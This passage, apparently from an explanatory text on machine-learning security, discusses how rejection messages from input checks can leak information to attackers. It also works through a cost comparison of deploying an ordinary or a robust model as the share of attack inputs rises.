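Monitoring supplies the new examples, but it can also inform the attacker. Practitioners who reviewed a protocol for checking inputs in *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems* (2025) recommended returning a generic error and recording the real reason internally. This hides which check caught the attacker but still reveals that the input was rejected, and the attack on Blacklight needed only that information. The generic error therefore helps most if legitimate users sometimes see it too, or if the system delays its response.

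The logs also let the company update q and k. Suppose it released the ordinary model when attackers sent 0.02% of inputs and a successful attack did 100 times as much damage as an ordinary error. If the attackers' share rises to 0.1%, above the 0.078% threshold, the robust model would now be expected to result in less total damage.
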